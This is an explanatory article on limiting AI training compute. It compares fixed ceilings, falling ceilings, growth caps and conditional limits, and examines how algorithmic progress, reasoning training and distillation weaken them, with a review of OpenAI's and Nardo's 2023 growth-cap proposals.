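# Growth caps and fixed ceilings on AI training compute

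## What a limit on training compute restricts

A regulator who wants AI to advance more slowly can limit how much computation a developer may use to train a single model. The limit can stay fixed, fall every year, or grow more slowly than developers would otherwise increase their training runs. Researchers, AI companies and treaty drafters have proposed such designs since 2023. The designs differ little in the first year, but after five years the largest training run under one can be hundreds of times the largest under another.

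### Counting the operations

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next token. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as one addition or one multiplication.

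Chip makers use the similar abbreviation FLOP/s for operations per second, a measure of speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. A limit on training compute is a limit on distance, so a developer with slow chips can still reach it by using more of them or running them for longer.

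For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction from the token takes two, because the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Developers seldom publish the two numbers that go into the rule, so outsiders guess. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on about 60 tokens for each of them. Many current models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only those active parameters count in the rule. Nesov's figures imply 27 trillion training tokens,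 and 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion is about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used as a yardstick, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, 25,000 H100s would finish the run in about twelve weeks.

The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Growth of 0.2 OOMs a year means multiplying by 10^0.2 each year, a 58% increase, which compounds to a factor of ten over five years.

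There is no agreed standard for which operations count toward the total. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published estimates typically cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text. They leave out test runs and everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Under the European Union's AI Act, the total also includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The difference may not matter much for a rough estimate, but it matters for a legal limit, because a limit on pretraining alone would let the developer use as much compute as it liked in the later stages.

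### Why regulators would pick compute

AI progress depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, and a government could try to restrict any of these. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that compute is easier to govern than the other three. A large training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Chips are physical goods, so a government can keep them from a particular buyer, which is much harder to do with an algorithm or a dataset. Inspectors can measure what the chips do. Very few companies design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that make them, and at some steps there is only one.

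A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when a regulator can still refuse the training run. A test of the finished model's abilities comes too late for a regulator who wanted to stop the model from being built.

These conveniences would matter little if compute were not closely related to what models can do. The evidence for this relationship comes mainly from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources used in training and the model's prediction error, called its loss. Loss falls quite smoothly as compute, parameters and data increase. In a 2024 analysis of training compute, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that increases in scale account for about two-thirds of the performance gains in language models over the preceding decade.

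Particular skills track compute much less closely than loss does. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a benchmark of simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who sets a ceiling can therefore predict the best permitted model's loss fairly well but its abilities only poorly. Some dangerous systems may also need very little compute. Heim and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins after fewer than 10^23 operations, at most about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A ceiling set for the largest language models would not restrict a specialised system of that size, and one low enough to do so would also restrict many harmless models.

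### How fast training compute has been growing

How much a limit slows developers depends on how much compute they would have used without it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024. The factor was 4.1 for all notable models and 5.3 for models that were among the ten largest when they came out, with a slowdown to about 4.2 for the latter group after 2018.

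Epoch AI tested the range by projecting forward from GPT-3, which came out in May 2020 and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If training compute grew fourfold each year, the largest model would take 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. If it grew fivefold, the largest would take 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 came out that month and took an estimated 2 × 10^25.

The newest estimate is at the top of the old range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 OOMs a year or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is four to six times a year. As of mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI listed was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

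The largest training runs may not keep growing five times a year even without a limit. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and frontier developers were on course to reach that length around 2027. Growth may slow once runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster. The supply of chips may also slow growth. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so if the largest runs keep growing five times a year, they must take a growing share of the world's supply. If unrestricted growth fell to three times a year, a limit that looks severe against the current rate would seem milder.

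The most capable model also doesn't always come from the largest training run. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some of those set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which reported figures from the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. backslashN noted that the compute total includes the later stages of training. Nesov thinks the strongest Claude models probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A ceiling at that level at the start of 2026 would have ruled out another training run as large as Grok 4's but still allowed most of that year's Claude models.

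### Effective compute

Kaplan's explanation was algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute is a way to put the methods and the operations into one number. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 at the reference date. Suppose the methods of 2028 need a quarter as many operations as those of 2026 for the same result. Then A is 4, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2028 achieves the same result as a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would have in 2026. The growth rates of C and A add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), so if C grows by 0.2 OOMs a year and A by 0.3, E grows by 0.5.

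A limit on training compute holds down C and leaves A alone, at least on paper. In practice the two are not independent.

Many improvements in method help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers. In the example, a technique might save only about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Under a low ceiling, developers may therefore gain less from new methods than the figures for frontier models suggest, which would help the regulator.

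Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and a cap on the largest training run does not cover that compute. A company at the ceiling could use its chips for experiments, which would work against the regulator by speeding up software progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. On that formula, a company that doubles its experimental compute and keeps its research labour the same speeds up its software progress by about 37%. Tadepalli sees the importance of experimental compute as a reason to restrict it directly.

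### Four kinds of limit

A fixed ceiling is a maximum that stays the same from year to year, such as a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A falling ceiling drops over time, for example by half each year, usually to offset algorithmic progress. A growth cap lets the maximum rise each year at a set rate, such as 58%, that is slower than growth without the cap.

A conditional limit rises only when developers have shown that stated safeguards work, however long that takes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes one such proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. AI companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki's limits would apply mainly to pretraining loss, so a conditional limit need not be set in FLOP.

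The following example illustrates how much these designs differ. Suppose every limit starts at 10^26 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency doubles each year. The doubling is a round number chosen for illustration, since the real rate is disputed, and the rate matters a great deal. Without a limit, training compute grows fivefold each year.

| Design | Largest run after five years | Growth in effective compute over five years |
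|---|---|---|
| Falling ceiling, halved each year | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | none |
| Fixed ceiling | 10^26 FLOP | 32 times |
| Growth cap of 58% a year | 10^27 FLOP | 320 times |
| No limit | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 100,000 times |

The table has no row for the conditional limit because its path depends on when the safeguards pass, which nobody can know in advance. Measured in orders of magnitude, the growth cap halves the growth rate of effective compute, and the fixed ceiling cuts it by 70%. Only the falling ceiling stops the growth, and it does so only because the example lowers the ceiling exactly as fast as the methods improve. A real regulator would have to estimate that rate and keep correcting the estimate.

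Most compute figures in existing law are reporting thresholds rather than limits on training. Crossing one triggers legal duties, such as notifying the government or testing the model for dangerous abilities, but a developer that meets them may train a model as large as it likes. The AI Act contains such a threshold, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. Thresholds and limits are easy to confuse because the same figure, such as 10^26 FLOP, can serve as either. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter to pick out models for a closer look, which is much less restrictive than a ban.

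### What to compare

The table covers only part of what a government would want to know before choosing. How capabilities change while the limit holds depends on how fast methods improve under it and on what developers do with chips that they may not put into one large run. The limit could also end, because agreements lapse, governments change and parties cheat. If computing power has accumulated by then, developers could use it all at once (a compute overhang), so a design that gives the slowest progress in theory could lead to the most sudden jump. The limit also needs continued support, but the companies under it give up revenue every year that it lasts, and governments have to trust that their rivals are keeping to it as well.

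## How better algorithms weaken a fixed ceiling

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP permits more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. The yearly gain depends mainly on *a*, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year.

### Five years of compounding

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the yearly growth factors multiply too. If a limit lets training compute grow by a factor g each year, then:

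growth in effective compute over n years = (g × a)^n

Suppose the limit on training compute is multiplied by g each year, and better algorithms multiply the effective compute from the same hardware by a each year. After n years, the limit allows (ga)^n times as much effective compute as at the start. A fixed ceiling has g = 1, so effective compute can still grow by a factor of a^n. A growth cap of 58% a year has g = 1.58, so the factor is (1.58a)^n. To hold effective compute constant, g must equal 1/a, which means the regulator has to divide the ceiling by a every year.

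The table shows this for two values of a. Threefold a year is close to an older estimate for language models, and sixfold a year is the central figure in a newer one. Every limit starts at 10^26 FLOP, and training compute grows fivefold a year without a limit.

| Design | Largest run after five years | Growth in effective compute, a = 3 | Growth in effective compute, a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling ceiling, divided by a each year | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP (a = 3) or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a = 6) | none | none |
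| Fixed ceiling | 10^26 FLOP | 243 times | 7,776 times |
| Growth cap of 58% a year | 10^27 FLOP | 2,430 times | 77,760 times |
| No limit | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 760,000 times | 24 million times |

The fixed ceiling still slows developers a good deal. If a is 3, they need about 2.5 years under it to make the progress they would otherwise make in one. If a is 6, they need 1.9 years. Under the growth cap, they need 1.7 and 1.5 years, respectively. The faster methods improve, the less either restriction slows developers.

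A falling ceiling avoids this problem, but it soon affects small developers. To cancel out five years of sixfold annual progress, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could complete a run of that size in about a year, and a server with eight of them could do it in less than seven weeks. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $27,000. Such a ceiling would apply to university groups, small start-ups and some hobbyists. It would also be much harder to enforce, because training runs are easy to detect only when they need thousands of chips.

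If a is 3, the ceiling ends at 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above GPT-3's training compute. The eight-chip server would take four years to reach that, so the regulator could still concentrate on organisations with sizeable clusters. Because the two rates differ so much in practice, it would help to know which is more accurate.

### Estimating the rate

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, because they can't observe it directly. This is difficult because models from different years have usually been tested on different benchmarks. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 test results to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability number and each benchmark has a difficulty number, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are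 equal.

They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the gain from using more compute with the same methods. The other term, b, rises as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

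This estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k, which is estimated from twelve models from one company. The LLaMA family alone gives fivefold progress a year, LLaMA 2 fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year. At 1, methods don't improve, so a fixed ceiling stops the growth of effective compute. At 50, effective compute under the same ceiling grows about 300 million times in five years. Ho and colleagues trusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure less than the others but had no strong reason to drop it.

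The best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. From the same data, Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute had stopped growing, better methods would still have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central figures, a fixed ceiling would have removed a little less than half of the yearly improvement.

The rate can also change while a limit is in force. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capabilities began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The models' prediction error on a fixed set of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs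 could explain part of each change, so neither gives a new value for a. But a regulator who set a five-year schedule in 2023 would have had to guess at both changes.

### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies know much more about their own efficiency than outsiders do and rarely publish what they know, so Kaplan's disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train attracted attention. Many took considerably less. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years.

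Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute and that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead.

An upper bound on compute doesn't determine the value of *a*. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being seen as efficient, although McCandlish said that the disclosure weakened Anthropic's competitive position and that the lower threshold might cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals'.

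Nesov's guesses in backslashN's thread illustrate how better algorithms can make a ceiling less effective. Suppose Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have prohibited that training run. Nesov thinks pretraining improvements that became available after the run roughly triple effective compute. A developer using them could train an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, which the ceiling would allow.

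### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula that Ho and colleagues used assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. They said they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and it seems to be wrong for the most important improvements.

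According to an older estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. To see where this gain came from, researchers removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

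Most of the missing gain came from the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the budget of a notable model in 2023, gave a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. With the smaller improvements, the total gain was 3,360-fold, or about a factor of 2.1 a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only 20-fold.

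The exact figures seem less certain than the direction of the result, because the researchers extrapolated very far from tiny models, and over that distance a small error in a curve's slope becomes a large error in the estimate. They also ran no experiments on training data and included no methods from after 2023.

If this pattern continues, a fixed ceiling works better than expected from a = 6. Part of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress came from applying the same methods in ever larger runs, and a fixed ceiling stops runs from getting larger. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. As developers train these models with more compute each year, the models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The comparison with the Transformer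 is more useful to a regulator, because developers under a new ceiling would already be using Transformers.

Scale dependence creates the opposite error for a falling ceiling. A method that saves five-sixths of the compute at 10^26 FLOP may save much less at 10^22. A regulator who divided the ceiling by 6 each year would then lower it faster than methods improved at the permitted scale, and the best permitted model would get worse. This is a stricter policy than holding capabilities constant, though some supporters of a falling ceiling might welcome it.

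*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with a different formula for effective compute:

E = min(A, C) × C

Here C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, in comparable units. If a ceiling holds C at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles effective compute, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing because the training runs are too small to benefit. In this case, a fixed ceiling eventually stops progress.

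The same paper offers another explanation for the pattern that is less favourable to a ceiling. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep getting larger. If they knew that no run could exceed 10^26 FLOP, they would have good reason to look for methods that work best at that size. The historical record can't show how well they would do, since developers have never worked under such a limit.

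Davidson thinks that scale dependence distorts the companies' own estimates only a little, because they probably compare each model with methods from the year before. In another made-up example, a company scales up from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and finds that its new methods are 3.3 times as efficient. If it had tested them at the old scale, it would have found a factor of 2.5. Even a modest correction like this matters to a regulator setting a long schedule, because over five years a yearly factor of 3.3 compounds to about 400 and a factor of 2.5 to about 100.

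Better training data is another source of progress, and it helps even in very small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using combinations of published model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The tests were easy, the results were noisy, and the experiment couldn't include companies' unpublished methods.

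At 1.9 times a year, effective compute under a fixed ceiling would grow about 24-fold in five years, compared with 7,776-fold at six times a year. The figure for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is probably between these, since more methods help at that scale than at 10^19 FLOP. A regulator could reasonably expect a fixed ceiling to weaken every year, but has little basis for estimating how much.

### Research also uses compute

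The calculations so far assume that the limit doesn't affect *a*. But if a ceiling made researchers' experiments harder, it would lower *a* and hold capabilities down for longer than the table suggests.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even do worse than the method it would replace. A developer who can't run a large test may therefore never learn that the method works better at scale. The researchers conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

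Their own experiments also suggest a reply, because the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than current ones. Researchers can compare two methods at several small sizes and extend the curves to larger ones. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a company could run hundreds of these experiments at 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP each. Only a very low ceiling would directly prevent most of them.

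A single training run may use only a small part of Anthropic's computing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Nesov guessed that training a Claude Opus 4 model took 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require about 50 million hours on H100s. At $3 an hour, that is $150 million, or 1.5% of the quarter's spending. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic said that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

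Much of the rest goes to serving customers, so the figures don't show how much Anthropic spends on research. Still, a ceiling on the largest run would leave nearly all of this spending unrestricted.

The formula Tadepalli uses for software progress gives a rough idea of what a limit on experiments could achieve. Halving a company's experimental compute while keeping its research labour the same would slow its software progress by 27%, reducing a sixfold yearly gain to about 3.7-fold. Over five years under a fixed ceiling, effective compute would then grow about 700 times instead of 7,776. The exponents in the formula come from one researcher's model and could easily be wrong, but because the gains compound, even a modest slowdown in research would greatly reduce effective compute over several years.

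AI systems now do some of the research work, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much they speed it up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In Tadepalli's summary, METR attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more compute for experiments, and that AI's share is below half once this is counted. Outsiders can't easily check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

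Under Tadepalli's formula, AI that multiplied research labour by ten would make progress 3.5 times as fast if experimental compute stayed the same, and ten times as fast if experimental compute also grew tenfold. Holding experimental compute fixed would therefore prevent much of the acceleration, but not all of it. McCandlish expects AI's growing role in research to speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow.

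In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a wider limit that would cover all the compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities. Deciding what counts is difficult because a company could relabel an experiment as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work than miss useful research. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to use their remaining compute for safety work, although inspectors would have more disputes to settle. A government could also prohibit research into better training methods, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed in a draft treaty, but such research is much harder to detect than a large training run.

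### Compute that the total misses

Even if methods stopped improving, a single ceiling on total training compute would leave developers some ways to build a more capable model. They now follow pretraining with substantial reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Much of this is reasoning training, which teaches the model to work through a problem at length before answering.

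A 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind described how training compute has become a weaker measure of capability. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide. OpenAI then released o1, a reasoning model that Epoch AI believes is based on GPT-4o. The added reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

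Counting reinforcement learning toward the ceiling would help less than one might expect. A developer at the limit could cut pretraining by 10% and use the freed operations for reasoning training. With the average k that Ho and colleagues found, the cut would lower capability by about 0.02 units. On the same scale, o1 at its highest setting is 0.51 units above GPT-4o. This trade may become less attractive as developers do more reasoning training, because the first operations probably bring the largest gains. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, so reasoning could soon make up most of the training total.

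A model can benefit from compute used to train or run other models. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one and gains much of its ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute used to train that model. If a rule counts only the compute used to train the small model, a developer that had a powerful model before the ceiling took effect could use it to train a series of strong small models under the ceiling. Developers also use models to write training data for other models, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. President Biden's executive order, unlike the AI Act, did not count this compute. According to Epoch AI, neither framework counts the compute used to train separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

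A developer can also improve a finished model without further training, by connecting it to a web browser or coding tools or by letting it spend more time on each question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to as much as ten times more pretraining compute, at a higher cost per answer. The sixfold estimate of *a* already includes some of this gain, because Ho and colleagues measured finished models on benchmarks and many of the recent ones were reasoning models. Adding the two estimates together would therefore count some of the gain twice.

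Regulators could respond to better pretraining methods by periodically lowering the ceiling. Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough when the training process is changing, because little is known about how much capability each kind of compute provides or how the kinds interact. It still considers training compute useful as a filter, but a ceiling relies on the number more heavily than a filter does. A ceiling also leaves developers free to buy more chips and run the permitted models for longer, and limiting this use would affect their ordinary customers too.

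## The 2023 proposal to let training compute grow 58% a year

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4. The statement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than people. In one sentence, OpenAI raised the idea of limiting how fast training runs grow, rather than how large they are. It wrote that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to accept a common limit on the growth rate of compute used to create new models.

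A growth limit suited OpenAI's wider argument. The company thought society could not and should not stop AGI forever, but it wanted a gradual transition, so that people could try each generation of models and governments could write rules while the stakes were fairly low. Under a growth limit, developers can still release a better model every year. OpenAI also thought slower progress in the final stages would be easier to make safe.

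OpenAI gave no rate, no starting date and no way to tell when the point had come. In the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared the company to an oil firm that promises to act on climate change later and keeps pumping until then. He worried that such a firm would wait for a final proof of danger that never arrives.

A few weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, quoted OpenAI's sentence and responded, "We agree. That point is now." But the letter, which had 27,565 signatories by May 5, asked for a different measure. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. The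 letter contains no compute figure or test for deciding which systems are more powerful than GPT-4, and no limit on growth after the pause.

A temporary pause is stricter than a growth cap at first, but the cap soon becomes stricter. Suppose training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year. Developers who stop for six months and then resume fivefold annual growth remain a factor of 2.2 behind the unrestricted trend. Developers under a cap of 58% a year, starting from the same level, fall that far behind after about eight months, and the gap keeps widening.

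OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2023 with *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, which offers two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a project for many of the developers to join, or everyone could agree to limit "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier", rather than compute, to a certain amount a year. An international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would back the agreement. The three thought that stopping altogether would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then, because such systems become cheaper to build every year and more groups are trying.

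A limit on capability covers better algorithms as well as larger training runs, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute ceiling. But it needs a unit of capability, and the founders didn't suggest one. They expected tracking compute and energy use to help with enforcement.

### A schedule to 2050

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), posted on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum eight days after the pause letter, proposed that humanity keep the growth of machine learning training compute below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 until 2050. That limit is equivalent to 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

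Nardo credited the 58% figure to Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI compute. It is roughly the rate at which training compute grew before deep learning. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected compute estimates for 123 milestone systems and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Compute for the very large models that companies began training in late 2015 seemed to double more slowly, every ten months, but that estimate rests on only 16 models.

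The historical doubling time of 21.3 months equals growth of 0.17 OOMs, or 48%, a year, which the researchers rounded up to 0.2. The data are too sparse to distinguish 48% from 58%, but the difference compounds to a factor of seven between 2022 and 2050. Nardo did not argue that 0.2 is a safe rate, and deliberately gave no specific justification for it so that people with different reasons for slowing AI could support the same number.

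The limit for each year follows from one formula:

log10(limit in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The proposed limit on training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 2026, 4.0 × 10^25 for 2030, 4.0 × 10^27 for 2040 and 4.0 × 10^29 for 2050.

The 24 in the formula stands for 10^24 FLOP, Nardo's figure for a large training run in 2022. Nardo started the schedule on January 1 of that year, almost fifteen months before the post came out, because starting it on the day of the negotiations would reward anyone who delayed them. Nardo estimated that training runs were growing by 0.5 OOMs a year, so a developer who delayed the talks by a year would start the schedule 0.5 OOMs higher and give up only 0.2 OOMs of permitted growth. The net gain of 0.3 OOMs would double the limit in every later year. With a past start date, delaying the talks can't raise the limits, although a developer can still train larger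 models while the talks continue.

GPT-4 was already far above this schedule. Nardo put its training compute at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which the formula reaches on March 29, 2029, six years after the model came out. Epoch AI has since estimated 2.1 × 10^25, which would bring the date forward to August 2028. The post is unclear about what should happen to GPT-4 in the meantime. Its rule is that no model above the limit may exist, so OpenAI would have to withdraw GPT-4. But Nardo expected the economy to spend those years adapting to GPT-4, so Nardo probably meant to forbid only larger models.

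### The 2026 limit and recent models

Developers passed the schedule's later milestones years early. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a level the schedule allows from 2027. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, which the schedule doesn't allow until 2032. On current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

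The table compares the training compute of five models with the 2026 limit of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the 2026 limit | Schedule would allow it in | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.9 | October 2025 | 148 |
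| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 | December 2026 | 150 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 | November 2029 | 129 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 | February 2031 | 150 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 79 | mid-2035 | 147 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, would have been just within the limit. On Epoch AI's figures, it matches Grok 4's score with about 1/86 of the training compute, and it scores 19 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with less than a sixth of that model's compute. The best model on the same list, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161. So a cap on operations alone, at the 2026 level, would have kept the strongest models off the market while allowing one roughly as good as the best of mid-2025. This may somewhat overstate how good models would have been under the cap, because the developers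 of the permitted models could study larger models and perhaps train on their outputs, which would have been harder if everyone had kept to the schedule.

It is less clear where Anthropic's models would stand. Kaplan said that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but a model could fit that description and still use up to sixteen times the limit. When companies disclose little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which equals 1.7 years of growth at the permitted 0.2 OOMs a year. A regulator would therefore need the companies' own records to enforce a cap that rises 58% a year.

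Even with perfect records, the number of training operations would not be a good guide to progress from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop partly to commercial pressure. OpenAI was getting large gains from the later stages of training and probably didn't want to spend the extra time on a bigger run. A cap on operations would have constrained GPT-5 less than the weaker model it replaced.

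### Counting better algorithms against the limit

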